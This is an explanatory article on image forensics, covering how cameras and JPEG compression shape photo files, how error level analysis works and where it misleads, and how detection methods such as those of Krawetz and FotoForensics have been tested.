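# Image forensics: how analysts detect edited and misattributed photographs, and how far the methods can be trusted

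## What a photo file contains and what analysts are asked about it

Image forensics is the examination of digital photographs to establish where they came from, whether anyone changed them, and whether they show what their publishers claim. Courts, police forces, newsrooms, insurers, scientific journals and private individuals use it. Analysts examine the data stored alongside the pixels, statistical traces in the pixels, the geometry of the scene, and earlier copies of the same picture. To recognise a suspicious trace, they first need to know which traces an unedited photograph contains, and there are many because cameras heavily process the pictures they take.

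### From light to pixels

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, small devices that turn light into electrical charge, normally one for each pixel. Their measurements are never exact. Light arrives as separate photons, so two photodiodes facing the same evenly lit wall count slightly different numbers of them (shot noise), and heat in the electronics adds more random variation. Noise is worst in phones because their sensors are so small. *Mobile Computational Photography*, a 2021 survey by Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, gives the size of a modern phone sensor as roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for a full-size camera. The phone collects far less light and has to amplify a weaker signal, which also amplifies the noise.

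A photodiode measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, usually in the pattern that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. Each pixel records one of the three colours, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues point out that software has therefore estimated two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph.

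The camera's processing chip also subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours, brightens the corners (where the lens delivers less light), and divides each colour channel by an estimate of the lighting so that white paper comes out white. It then adjusts the colours to suit the manufacturer's taste, using tables that teams of experts tune by eye. Delbracio and colleagues note that a manufacturer may give the same camera livelier colours for buyers in Asia and South America than for buyers in Europe and North America. Tone mapping reduces the 1,024 brightness levels of a typical phone sensor to the 256 of an ordinary image file. Noise reduction smooths the result, and sharpening exaggerates its edges.

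Most phones now build the picture from several exposures. The camera app continuously records frames into a short memory buffer. When the user presses the shutter button, the phone picks one frame from about that moment, aligns the neighbouring frames with it and merges them. HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames tile by tile. Where a tile does not line up, for instance because somebody moved, it uses only the chosen frame. This can leave some parts of the merged frame noisier than others, and the phone has to even out the noise afterwards.

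### From pixels to a JPEG

The last stage is compression, which makes the file smaller. It usually uses JPEG, an international standard set out in CCITT's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (1992). The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For every block it computes 64 frequency values, each giving the amount of one fixed pattern. The patterns range from a flat tone through broad gradients to a fine checkerboard, and adding them together in those amounts rebuilds the block. Up to this point, the only losses are tiny arithmetic errors.

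Quantization is where the loss happens. The file carries tables of step sizes, with one whole number from 1 to 255 for each of the 64 frequencies. The encoder divides each frequency value by its step and rounds, and the program that later opens the file multiplies back:

stored value = round(frequency value ÷ step)

restored value = stored value × step

If a frequency value is 37 and the step is 10, the encoder divides to get 3.7 and stores 4, which the decoder turns back into 40. The error of 3 is permanent because every value from 35 to just under 45 is stored as the same 4. A value of 4 in the same position rounds to 0, which removes that pattern from the block. Encoders generally use larger steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones because viewers are least likely to notice the loss of fine detail. The encoder then packs the stored numbers, many of them zeros, without further loss.

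The result of a second save depends on the settings. Saving again with the same step leaves 40 unchanged, because 40 divided by 10 is exactly 4 (real files drift a little, because the decoder also rounds the pixels to whole numbers). With a step of 7, 40 becomes 5.71, rounds to 6 and comes back as 42. If the camera had used a step of 7 from the start, the original 37 would have become 35. Two files of the same scene, saved at the same final quality, can therefore contain different numbers depending on what happened to them earlier. Much of compression-based forensics consists of telling such histories apart, including error level analysis (ELA), in which an analyst saves a picture again and compares how much its parts change.

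A photo file contains compressed pixels and metadata written by the camera, such as the capture time, the exposure settings and often the GPS location. A file exactly as the camera or phone wrote it is called camera-original. Few pictures stay that way for long. Websites routinely resave them, which means decoding and compressing them again, and this changes the data even if nobody edits anything. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of FotoForensics, a free photo-analysis site, Facebook replaces the original metadata with its own and saves the picture again at low quality. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* on common mistakes gives a plausible example of an online photo altered six times with no intent to deceive: someone resizes it, uploads it to Facebook, crops a downloaded copy, passes it through the image host Imgur, brightens it and posts it to Twitter.

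### Four questions inside "is it real?"

People who bring a picture to an analyst usually ask whether it is real. That bundles together four questions, which need different evidence and often have different answers:

- Is the file camera-original?
- Did anyone alter the content after capture?
- Did software generate the picture, or part of it?
- Is the caption true?

A picture can be edited, generated, misattributed, or all three. An edited photograph is one whose pixels someone changed after capture, beyond the changes that simply resaving the file makes. A generated picture, or region of a picture, was produced by software rather than recorded by a sensor. A misattributed photograph comes with a false date, place, author or event, whether or not anyone changed its pixels.

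| Case | Camera-original? | Altered after capture? | Generated content? | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | No | Same objects, less of the scene | No | Can mislead about what lay outside the frame |
| Colour correction | No | Tones only | No | Usually unaffected |
| Automatic phone processing | Yes | No | Sometimes | False if it promises a single instant |
| Object removed with a phone's AI tool | No | Yes | Yes, in the filled region | False if the object mattered |
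| Photo of a forged document | Can be | No | No | False if it calls the document genuine |
| Untouched photo, false date | Yes | No | No | False |

Of the four questions, whether a file is a camera original is the easiest to answer in the negative, since one contrary trace is enough. The FotoForensics tutorial recommends that analysts start by assuming the picture came straight from the camera and look for anything that contradicts this, instead of trying to prove that somebody modified it. If they find nothing, the assumption is plausible but not confirmed. If they find a contradiction, it doesn't necessarily show that somebody altered the picture's content. The name Photoshop in the metadata, for example, may only mean that somebody shrank the picture for a website.

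Whether an edit is acceptable depends on who is asking. Cropping can remove a bystander who explains the scene without changing the objects that remain, and colour correction changes every pixel without changing any object. According to FotoForensics's introductory page, photojournalism permits cropping, minor touch-ups and colour changes to the whole picture, insurers want files straight from the camera, and people who investigate UFO photographs treat anything else as a sign of alteration. Strong colour correction also complicates analysis, because some forensic tools respond to it much as they do to a pasted object.

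Phone processing makes it harder to classify a photo as original or edited. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in August 2025, have a feature called Auto Best Take that turns on automatically for group portraits. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, it analyses up to 150 frames over several seconds to find one in which everybody looks right, and blends several frames if there is none. The blended file is camera-original and nobody has edited it, but it may show a moment that never took place.

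The Pixel 10 Pro's long zoom goes further by running a diffusion model (a generative neural network) inside the camera app. AppleInsider's *Pixel 10 Pro 10x zoom is AI slop dressed up as photography* objects that the model generates detail the sensor never recorded, and that beyond 30x the phone has stopped capturing reality. AppleInsider covers a competitor's products and its tone reflects that, but the mechanism is not in dispute, since Google itself advertises the model. A photograph can therefore be both camera-original and partly generated.

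AI processing inside phones is already a practical problem for automatic detectors. A media-forensics researcher told RSIP Vision, which publishes interviews with computer-vision specialists, that when the researcher's group ran its algorithms on recent internet pictures, "basically everything is coming back as fake", and blamed this processing. One interview without figures is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the explanation is plausible because a detector that looks for traces of neural-network processing will also find them in ordinary phone photos.

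Removing an object with a phone's AI tool is a clearer case, because a person chose to change what the picture shows. The software fills the gap with generated content, a process called inpainting. Forensic Focus' *GMDSOFT Tech Letter Vol. 16*, a notice the forensics company GMDSOFT wrote for investigators, opens with a crime-scene photo that is missing an object. It names Samsung's Photo Assist and Apple's Clean Up as features that let anyone remove objects in a few taps.

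Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the field's best-known researchers, edited a photo on a Pixel 9 by marking a region and typing "add a monster". In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), Farid explained that the result is difficult to detect because most of the picture is still natural, so a model trained to sort whole images into natural and AI-generated will struggle. It is more useful to ask which parts somebody changed and how much change is too much. Farid found an artifact that revealed the altered region but chose not to publish it. Google has stopped trying to sort pictures into "AI" and "not AI". It prefers to separate media that carry verifiable proof of how they were made, in the form of signed metadata, from media that do not.

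If someone prints a fake letter and photographs it, the file's pixels, compression and metadata are all in order, because the photo is genuine and only its subject is false. FotoForensics uses the words "real" and "authentic" to separate these two questions, and warns that staged scenes pose the same problem. Tests on the file cannot detect this kind of deception, so an analyst has to examine the document shown in the photo, for instance its typeface or letterhead.

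An untouched photo with a false date defeats the same tests for the same reason. The false date need not be a lie. Many cameras ignore time zones and daylight saving, and their clocks drift, so a camera-original file can carry the wrong time without anyone changing it. Editors also make mistakes. In December 2006 USA Today reported on a new video by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second in command of al-Qaeda, and correctly described the black turban, white robe and plain brown backdrop. The picture beside the story was a frame from a different video, released that September. An analyst could examine that frame's pixels closely without learning that it came from the wrong video.

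### Krawetz, FotoForensics and the academic field

The USA Today example comes from a paper that did a lot to bring image forensics to a general audience. Neal Krawetz, who runs the company Hacker Factor, presented it in August 2007 at the Black Hat Briefings, a computer security conference. Krawetz (2007), in *A Picture's Worth*, divided the work into four approaches:

1. Observation, meaning a careful look with no tools: light direction, reflections that do not match the scene, people who seem to float above the ground, duplicated objects.
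2. Basic enhancement, such as sharpening or changing the contrast, to make details readable.
3. File format analysis, which covers metadata and the JPEG quantization tables.
4. Advanced analysis of the image signal. ELA belongs here, together with two statistical techniques for separating regions with different histories.

Krawetz used enhancement to work out where and when a photo was taken, which signal analysis cannot do. The photo, of an illegal CD-copying workshop, was circulating without a place or date. Sharpening brought out Spanish text on a bottle of alcohol, including a word pointing to Madrid, and a poster announcing the DVD release of *Tarzan & Jane* on 26 March. The film came out on DVD in Spain on 26 March 2003. Krawetz reasoned that such posters go up a few months before a release and become hard to find soon after it, and dated the photo to between January and May 2003. The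 early limit is sound, but the late one is weaker because a poster can hang on a workshop wall for years. Krawetz also mentioned that nothing in the room came from a later year, but that does not rule out a later date.

Krawetz gave versions of the talk until 2010 and deliberately released no source code. Other people rebuilt the methods from his description, most often ELA because it is one of the simpler ones, and each version differed slightly. In 2010 Pete Ringwood put one of these versions online as errorlevelanalysis.com, where anyone could submit a picture for free. The site was immediately popular, and according to the FotoForensics help pages it introduced millions of people to photo forensics. When Ringwood retired it in 2012, Krawetz's company rebuilt it as FotoForensics, which is still running and had a major hardware upgrade in December 2025, according to its maintenance log.

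From the start, the site has left the verdict to its users. Its help pages compare it to a microscope, state that it will not tell visitors whether a picture is fake, and disclaim responsibility for wrong interpretations. Leaving the verdict to users is defensible because the industries that use photographs disagree on what "real" means, so no single automatic verdict could satisfy them all. But people without training get a striking image and no ruling on what it means. The site's tutorial includes a complaint about people who post "It's real!" or "It's fake!" on Twitter when the result only indicates low quality.

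University researchers were working on the same problems before the Black Hat talk. MIT Technology Review's *Photo Chop Shop* (2005) described the work of Jessica Fridrich, who used the noise that a camera leaves in its pictures, and of Nasir Memon, whose techniques failed once a file had been shrunk. Fridrich's method survived compression, and she was extending it to find altered regions, reasoning that uneven noise across a picture reveals tampering. That rule was reasonable for the cameras of 2005 but needs more care with phones that merge their frames tile by tile, although Fridrich's technique relies on correlations in the noise, not just its strength.

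Farid's research in this area goes back about as far, first at Dartmouth College, from 1999 to 2019, and then at Berkeley. Krawetz's papers cite a 2006 report by Farid on identifying cameras from their quantization tables, and the 2008 version also cites Farid's work with Micah Johnson on inconsistent lighting. More recently Farid has become known for tests based on geometry and physics. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, a profile in *Science* (Kupferschmidt, 2026), describes him checking shadows and reflections for consistency.

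Late in 2024, when asked whether fakes would ever become undetectable, Farid still usually answered "I don't know, but it hasn't happened yet". Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, reported from a New York Times profile that by June 2026 Farid had stopped trusting his own eyes. His distrust concerns looking at images, the first of Krawetz's four approaches, and doesn't show how well measurement still works. Both men have commercial interests in the subject. Krawetz sells a private version of FotoForensics to professional users, and Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which offers protection against manipulated media.

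### Two definitions of a real picture

*A Picture's Worth* (Krawetz, 2008), a revision of the Black Hat paper, proposes four categories of picture. A *real* picture has no digital enhancement apart from minimal scaling and cropping. A *digitally enhanced* picture is a real one that somebody has modified. *Computer graphics* covers any picture that did not start with a real image, and *enhanced computer graphics* covers rendered pictures that their makers later retouched. Andrea Bertaccini's 2006 rendering of Buzz Aldrin on the Moon, built in a 3D program and finished in Photoshop, belongs in the last category.

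The US Defense Cyber Crime Center, a military forensics organisation, used a much simpler rule, which counted a picture as real as long as its primary subject was real. The rule suits the child sexual abuse cases that the Center had in mind. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on such imagery could not extend to pictures made without a real child, so prosecutors needed to know whether the child in a picture existed, which retouching in the background did not affect.

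The two schemes classify a picture differently when it combines real elements in a false arrangement. In 2003 the photographer Brian Walski sent the Los Angeles Times a picture of a British soldier and a crowd in Basra that he had apparently combined from two of his own photographs. The picture is real under the Center's rule because the soldier was real, but digitally enhanced under Krawetz's scheme. The newspaper dismissed Walski after editors noticed that people in the crowd appeared twice.

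Each definition has a flaw. The Center's rule passes any picture with a genuine main subject, including a crime-scene photo in which somebody has erased the weapon on the table behind the body. Krawetz's second category is so broad that it includes both red-eye removal and the March 2005 Newsweek cover that set Martha Stewart's head on another woman's body. Krawetz's paper also treats cropping inconsistently, since its glossary lists cropping as a manipulation but its categories allow a slightly cropped picture to count as real.

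Generative editing broadens the second category further. Some AI editors use full regeneration, which rewrites every pixel of a photograph, including those outside the region the user wanted to change. Under a literal reading of Krawetz's scheme, the output counts as digitally enhanced, like the red-eye removal, because the picture started as a real one, even though no recorded pixel survives. Neither scheme covers captions, so the USA Today frame would have been classified the same way whether it ran with the right story or the wrong one.

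### How detection is scored

In 2007 the Center also provided 51 pictures for an early blind test of Krawetz's methods. The correct answer, real or computer graphics, was known for 45 of them, and Krawetz classified 39 of those correctly (86.67 percent). All six errors were false negatives (fakes classified as real), so there were no false positives (real pictures classified as fake). Four of the missed fakes were by award-winning computer artists, one of whom had spent more than two years on the same model.

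Krawetz's text counts 20 computer-made pictures among the 45, but the table implies 26, so the analysis caught either 70 or 77 percent of them. It wrongly flagged none of the real pictures, but there were only 25 of those, or 19 if the table is right. A method that wrongly flagged one real picture in ten would still make no mistakes on 25 of them about 7 percent of the time, and on 19 about 14 percent of the time. Krawetz himself stressed that the methods depend heavily on the person applying them, so the results reflect the analyst's skill as much as the technique. The test also covered only identifying computer graphics, which is a different task from finding edits.

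For edits, localization (marking the altered pixels) is more informative than judging the picture as a whole. Researchers compare the marked pixels with a map of those actually changed. Suppose a pasted object covers 10,000 pixels of a 1,000,000-pixel picture, and a tool marks 12,000 pixels, 8,000 of them on the object. The tool has missed 2,000 altered pixels and wrongly marked 4,000 untouched ones.

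Plain accuracy is useless here. The tool is right about 99.4 percent of the pixels, but a tool that marks nothing at all is right about 99 percent. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which ignores the untouched pixels that the tool correctly left alone:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + wrongly marked + missed)

In the example this gives 16,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 0.73. Marking nothing scores 0. Marking the whole picture scores about 0.02 because it produces 990,000 false marks and only 10,000 correct ones. A score of 1 requires marking every altered pixel and no others.

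The F1 score is a poor measure of how a tool handles untouched pictures. An untouched picture has no altered pixels, so a single wrong mark brings the score to 0, and a correct blank result gives zero divided by zero. If researchers compute F1 only on altered pictures, a tool can score well and still mark suspicious patches on every untouched one. Anyone judging a detector also needs its false-positive rate on untouched pictures, preferably ones that have been through a phone's processing and a few resaves, since those are the pictures people send in.

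## Error level analysis

Error level analysis (ELA) relies on the loss of fine detail when an image is saved as a JPEG. A later save cannot discard the same detail again, so an area that has already been heavily compressed should change less the next time than a newly added area.

### The procedure

1. Save a copy of the picture as a JPEG at a known quality. Krawetz uses 95%.
2. Subtract the copy from the picture, pixel by pixel and colour by colour, ignoring minus signs.
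3. Multiply the differences by a constant. They usually amount to a few brightness levels out of 256, which nobody can see. With a constant of 20, a difference of 2 becomes 40, a dark grey.
4. Examine the resulting map, where black means no change and brighter areas changed more. Compare edges with other edges and surfaces with other surfaces, and look for one that does not match its own kind.

In the 2008 version of *A Picture's Worth*, Krawetz demonstrated this on a photograph of a shelf. He saved it at 75% quality, opened it in Photoshop, copied some of the books to another spot and added a toy dinosaur. In a 95% ELA map, the copied books and the dinosaur were brighter than the rest of the shelf. Other areas also brightened slightly, which Krawetz attributed to Photoshop merging its layers and altering many pixels he had not edited. The test was favourable because he had made the edits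 himself and knew where to look.

The overall brightness of an ELA map depends on the multiplier and on how close the resave quality is to the quality of the picture, so only comparisons within one map are informative. According to the ELA tutorial on FotoForensics, a camera-original picture should be covered in white specks. But *Ranking of manipulated images in a large set using Error Level Analysis* (Wagenaar and Bosma, 2012) shows an original photo, saved at 96%, whose map is almost entirely black when resaved at 95%.

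### A worked example

In this example, a camera saves a photo with a quantization step of 10 for one of the 64 frequencies in a JPEG block. Somebody then adds an object and saves the file at the highest quality, with a step of 1, which leaves whole numbers unchanged. The analyst resaves the file for ELA with a step of 3.

| Part of the picture | Value at the start | After the camera's save (step 10) | After the ELA resave (step 3) | Error level |
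|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old faint detail | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New faint detail | 4 | Added later, so still 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Old strong texture | 16 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Old flat sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old detail and the new detail both started at 4. The camera's save rounded the old 4 down to 0, which the ELA resave doesn't change because 0 is a multiple of every step. The new 4 never went through the camera's save, so the resave can still round it. ELA is meant to reveal this difference.

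The old texture spoils it. Its 16 became 20 in the camera, and since 20 is not a multiple of 3, the ELA resave moves it to 21. That is the same error of 1 that the new object shows, and with whole numbers and a step of 3 no error can be larger than 1. So a block full of untouched texture can be as bright as a block of new content. A new object with a flat surface, on the other hand, can be as dark as the sky. (Real sky is not perfectly black, because the block's average brightness also shifts a little.)

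An error of 1 in a single frequency changes each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness level. The analyst sees the sum over many frequencies, and a block is bright when many of its frequencies have nonzero values. This can happen because the content is new or because it is detailed, and the map does not distinguish between the two causes.

The result also depends on the step the analyst picks. With an ELA step of 5 instead of 3, the old texture stays at 20 and shows no error, while the new 4 becomes 5 and still shows an error of 1, so only the new object is bright. An analyst who knew the camera's steps could make most of the old texture disappear this way, but with ELA the analyst usually has to guess. JPEG ghosts, a related method, involves searching a range of qualities for such effects. 29a.ch's *Image Error Level Analysis with HTML5*, an independent browser version of the tool,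 has a quality slider and an invitation to play with it until an anomaly appears. The developer tried it on a self-portrait edited in GIMP, and the fake part was clearly brighter. On a picture with an unknown history, moving the slider until something stands out is likely to turn up meaningless anomalies.

### What repeated saving does to a picture

Krawetz's explanation of why ELA works relies on the incorrect claim that saving a picture at 90% and then again at 90% is equivalent to saving it once at 81%. He reasoned that 90% of 90% is 81%.

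The quality setting does not measure how much of the picture survives. It selects a table of steps. The widely used libjpeg software, for settings of 50 and above, multiplies a standard table by (200 − 2 × quality) ÷ 100. That makes 0.20 at a quality of 90 and 0.38 at 81, so the steps at 81 are nearly twice as large. A standard step of 16 becomes 3 at quality 90 and 6 at quality 81. Take a frequency value of 40:

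- One save at 90 turns it into 39.
- A second save at 90 leaves it at 39, since 39 is already a multiple of 3.
- One save at 81 turns it into 42.

A second save with the same table and the same grid of blocks changes almost nothing. Krawetz noticed in the same paper that a Photoshop file saved for the web at "80%" used tables that his own formula rated at 91%, which is evidence that the percentages are only labels. Wagenaar and Bosma still repeated the multiplication rule four years later and plotted a curve for ten saves at 75%. By that rule the picture would end up at a quality of about 6%, but it would actually look much as it did after the first save.

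A picture resaved at a fixed setting stops changing much sooner than the roughly 64 resaves Krawetz gave. In *Tamper-Evident Image Using JPEG Fixed Points*, Si and Lyu (2025) proved that any 8-by-8 greyscale block, saved repeatedly with the same table, reaches a state that the next save reproduces exactly. Each save rounds the block's frequencies to multiples of their steps, then its pixels to whole numbers. Both roundings move the block to the nearest permitted values, so the gap between the two sets of values cannot grow. Because the number of possible blocks is finite, the gap must eventually stop shrinking. In their experiments on a million blocks, the blocks stopped changing after only a few saves.

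The proof is weaker for colour pictures. Si and Lyu extend it to them by arguing that the colour conversion is usually a one-to-one lookup. But according to FotoForensics, JPEG's whole-number conversion can reliably keep only about 2.4 million of the 16.7 million possible colours, and a conversion that merges colours is not one-to-one. Colour may be one reason why Krawetz's own illustration, a photo saved twice at 75%, has more black areas in its ELA map after the second save than after the first.

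Research on detecting a second save has found the same stability. A second save that removed a tenth of the quality would be easy to detect, but *Forensics of high quality and nearly identical JPEG image recompression* (Pasquini, Schöttle and colleagues, 2016) lists repeated compression at identical or nearly identical quality among the challenging cases. *Detection of Double JPEG Compression With the Same Quantization Matrix* (2022) also calls the task challenging, and reports that both the rounding errors and the stored values stabilize over successive saves.

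ELA maps tend to get darker as a picture travels around the internet because websites save it differently. One uses coarser compression steps, another shrinks the picture, and a third crops it so that the compression blocks fall in new places. A map's darkness depends mostly on the coarsest save, so it is a poor guide to the number of saves.

Analysts can count how many times a picture has been saved, but only under narrow conditions. Lai and Böhme (2013), in *Block Convergence in Repeated Transform Coding*, studied greyscale pictures saved at quality 100, where every step is 1. They called a block stable if another save left it unchanged, and found that the number of saves a block needs to become stable hardly depends on what the picture shows. The share of stable blocks can therefore be used to estimate the number of saves. Tested on three sets of photographs, this method gave the right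 number for every picture, up to a limit of four or five saves, after which nearly all blocks are stable. The analyst has to know which version of the JPEG arithmetic the software used and leave out perfectly flat blocks, which are stable from the start. When Lai and Böhme included flat blocks, they got 3 to 4 percent of the pictures wrong.

Lai and Böhme also used stable blocks to find an edit. Someone had removed a clock from a photo that had been saved once at quality 100, and the retouched area contained noticeably fewer stable blocks than its surroundings. Like ELA, this method involves saving the picture again and checking what changes. But Lai and Böhme know how many blocks should change in an untouched picture, whatever it depicts. Nobody knows how much change to expect with ELA at ordinary qualities, because texture also affects the result. Pasquini and Böhme (2018), in *Towards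 a Theory of JPEG Block Convergence*, later worked out the theory of how blocks become stable, again for greyscale pictures at quality 100.

Si and Lyu propose a way around the problem for people who want to protect their own pictures. The owner saves a photo repeatedly until it stops changing, then publishes that version. If someone alters it later, saving it once more with the same table changes only the altered blocks, which reveals them. The method doesn't help with a photo that nobody prepared in advance, which is the usual case.

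### From a bright patch to an edit

An analyst who concludes from a bright patch that somebody edited the picture relies on five premises:

1. The camera or software compressed the whole picture evenly.
2. Similar surfaces therefore have similar error levels.
3. Editing resets the blocks it touches.
4. Later saves have not erased the difference.
5. Nothing else causes such a difference.

Error level analysis (ELA) assumes that an unedited picture has been compressed evenly. A JPEG encoder normally applies one quantization table to every block of a channel, so a single save is even, but the picture may have been uneven before it was saved. For example, phones that merge several exposures tile by tile can leave uneven noise, which raises the error level. ELA also assumes that all earlier saves were JPEGs. FotoForensics runs the same JPEG test on every format it accepts, on the assumption that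 a file in another format started out as a JPEG. According to its tutorial, converting a much-resaved JPEG to WebP or to HEIC, the format iPhones use, can make it look freshly compressed, because those formats discard detail in a different way. The tutorial also notes that ELA does not apply to GIF files, which keep at most 256 colours.

Surfaces of similar material have similar error levels only if they are also similar in colour and contrast. Strongly contrasting colours within one block, such as black and white or orange and blue, raise its error level, while a uniform colour lowers it.

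The tutorial's sample image, a stock photograph by Petr Kratochvil of a smiling dancer against a white background, shows how easily an analyst can misread an ELA map. The background is completely black on the map and the dancer is not, so the tutorial concludes that somebody digitally whitened the background. That may be true, but an overexposed white studio wall would also be black on the map, because uniform white has no detail to lose. The tutorial also infers that somebody touched up the dancer's eyelashes, because they are brighter on the map than the edges of the nose and lips. But the metadata shows that the photo was last saved in Photoshop, and the same tutorial warns that Adobe products automatically sharpen high-contrast edges. That sharpening could have brightened the lashes, which are dark against pale skin.

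Editing resets the blocks, making them brighter on the map, when the new content still has detail that the old content has lost. An object from a picture that went through a coarser save has less detail left to lose than its surroundings, so it is darker. Krawetz found this in a joke picture that placed the "Alf Kid", a boy whose photograph people had edited and passed around for years, next to Osama bin Laden. The boy had a lower error level than the rest of the picture. A pasted object can therefore be brighter or darker than its surroundings, and if it happens to match them, the map does not reveal it.

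That seems to have happened with a photo of President George W. Bush's visit to the National Security Agency in January 2006, into which somebody inserted Admiral Ackbar, an alien from *Star Wars*. ELA showed Krawetz nothing abnormal in the altered version, so he relied on the lighting instead, which was darker on Ackbar's left side than on the people nearby. According to FotoForensics, a change to a single pixel may also go unnoticed, and a larger change affects its whole block, so ELA cannot show which pixels within the block were edited.

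In the worked example, the person who added the object saved the file at the highest quality. If the whole picture is later saved again with a step of 10, the new 4 becomes 0, just as the old one did in the camera, and ELA shows no error for either. An ordinary upload to a website with coarse compression settings can do this.

Krawetz's best-known example of the problem is a hoax photograph that circulated soon after 11 September 2001, showing a tourist posing on the roof of the World Trade Center while an airliner heads for the building. Krawetz concluded from a 95% ELA map that the last changes were the date stamp, the United Airlines stripe on the plane's nose and small alterations to the tourist. The plane had also been added but did not stand out, and Krawetz thought later saves had hidden it.

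The picture was already known to be a fraud, so the analyst could tell that the ELA map had failed to show the plane as an addition. Someone relying on the map alone would have taken the plane for part of the original scene. The changes he did identify, a date stamp and a painted stripe, are uncertain too, because sharp, contrasting marks are bright on most ELA maps whether or not anyone added them last.

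An analyst can accidentally erase the evidence. FotoForensics warns that the iPhone's browser, Mobile Safari, strips a picture's metadata and recompresses it at low quality before uploading it, so the analysis shows the effects of Safari's processing. The site generally advises looking for the best available copy, which is often the largest, and tracing news pictures back to the agency that supplied them.

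The weakest premise is that nothing else causes the difference. FotoForensics and Krawetz list several innocent causes. Photoshop sharpens edges and textures whenever it saves a JPEG. Shrinking a picture boosts its high-contrast edges. Recolouring changes every block, and Krawetz concedes that ELA cannot always distinguish it from other alterations. In a discussion on funsec, a computer security mailing list, Martin Tomasek (2009) wrote that no professional photographer sells unretouched photos, and that most people use Adobe's tools to convert raw camera files to JPEGs. If so, traces of Photoshop are normal in professional work.

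Newer phones can also make unedited photographs look processed. Where a resave changes the colour values more than the brightness, the map shows blue, purple or red patches that analysts call rainbowing. Until 2020, strong rainbowing suggested that somebody had saved the picture with an Adobe product. That year Apple's iOS 14 introduced automatic colour correction that also produces it, and some Android phones followed. Older cameras produce patches with smooth outlines, while Photoshop's follow the edges of the JPEG blocks, so analysts could tell them apart. Newer phones produce block-shaped patches too, and some don't let users turn the correction off.

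An ELA map can mislead even when a photograph really is a composite, as with Brian Walski's picture of a soldier and a crowd in Basra. Krawetz's reconstruction placed the join beside the soldier, who came from one photograph along with the people to his left, while the rest of the crowd came from the other. The ELA map showed the sky at one error level and all the people at another, which Krawetz attributed to recolouring. Anyone who read the map as an outline of the splice would have concluded that the sky had been replaced and missed the join in the crowd.

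### The edge-detection objection

The funsec discussion began when a subscriber praised Krawetz's blog post about a Victoria's Secret advertisement. Dan Kaminsky (2009), a security researcher, replied that much of Krawetz's output strongly resembled edge detection, a standard technique that traces the outlines in a picture. He wrote that any sharp detail would show up in every test. He did not doubt that Krawetz used the techniques as described, or that some manipulation is detectable, but he found some of the methods "a little interpret-y" and wanted more samples and open code. He criticized Krawetz's output in general and did not mention ELA by name.

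Krawetz, who brought ELA into image forensics, partly accepted the criticism that it only detects edges. He wrote that high-contrast edges, such as a zebra's stripes, can have a higher error level than the rest of a picture, but that they would appear greyish, not white, on a black background. He added that people who alter pictures prefer to work along edges, where cuts are harder to see. In the Victoria's Secret picture, the analysis showed the model's outline but not the edges inside it, which edge detection alone could not explain. In another picture, a sharp white halo on a dark background vanished completely under ELA.

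The halo is good evidence against the claim that ELA only detects edges. The worked example shows that an edge can vanish because values that are already multiples of the ELA step do not change. The example does not help an analyst decide whether a particular bright edge is natural. Krawetz's test for that is whether the edge looks greyish or white, which depends on the multiplier, the picture and the person looking.

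Krawetz, discussing open code, argued that people would validate nothing by running his program, but could compare results if they wrote their own from his description. Someone had already done this and got similar output. Such comparisons are a sensible way to check for programming mistakes, but they cannot show that bright patches come from edits, since two correct programs will produce the same misleading patch.

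Kaminsky answered that the sample was small and had not been checked against known answers. He brought up bite-mark and arson analysis, forensic fields whose errors had destroyed lives, and proposed a test in which he would supply 100 photos, about half of them altered. Krawetz would use identical settings for every file and return the raw output with his interpretation.

Krawetz agreed that hard numbers were necessary but preferred to leave blind tests to formal forensic organisations, saying he would otherwise have no time to improve the software. He cited the Defense Cyber Crime Center's test and two later ones in which he had been right about all of 25 images and about 96 percent of 80. These are good scores, but Krawetz used a whole set of methods, so they do not measure what ELA contributed. He added that the public misuse of another of his programs was a further reason to keep the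 code private.

### Tests on known edits

Wagenaar and Bosma, two students at the University of Amsterdam, ran a test much like the one Kaminsky had proposed. They took 300 photographs at the highest quality available, 100 each with a Canon compact camera, an iPhone 4 and a Samsung compact camera. A third person picked 30 at random, altered 29 of them and kept the changes secret until the analysis was finished. The students made ELA maps at 75%, 85% and 95% and ranked the pictures by several measures of brightness, such as the average of the brightest block.

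The maps made at 95% quality worked best. They put about three quarters of the 30 altered photos in the top half of the ranking, where chance would have put half. This is still of little practical use, because an investigator would have to open 150 photos to find about 22 altered ones. Some untouched photos also ranked high, and two of them stayed near the top at all three qualities. Some altered photos ranked high for the wrong reason. In one, somebody had copied a word, but the bright area that put the photo in the top ten was elsewhere in the image.

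The results depended heavily on the kind of edit:

| Edit | What the ELA maps showed |
|---|---|
| JPEG picture of a painting or of a mobile phone pasted in | Clear traces, and both photos at or near the top of most rankings |
| JPEG picture of a bottle cap pasted in | Visible at 95%; at 75% and 85% some untouched batteries looked equally suspicious |
| JPEG picture pasted onto a monitor, and another of an apple | No clear sign |
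| Typed text added to a sheet of paper | Clearly visible at 75% and 85%, but the photo ranked near the middle |
| Parts copied or covered within the same photo | No clear sign of the edit |

For the apple and the monitor, the students suspected that the pictures they pasted had the same quality as the photographs they pasted them into. This fits the worked example, where an object from a picture with the same compression history has no extra detail to lose.

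The last row contradicts Krawetz's bookshelf example, where the copied books stood out. The quality of the original files probably explains the difference. Krawetz began with a picture saved at 75% quality, which had already lost much of its detail, so the blocks that Photoshop rebuilt differed from those around them. The students began with camera files of the highest quality. The first save had discarded little from these, so a copied patch was much like the rest. Copying within a picture is a common way to hide an object, and ELA gave no useful sign of it on such high-quality originals.

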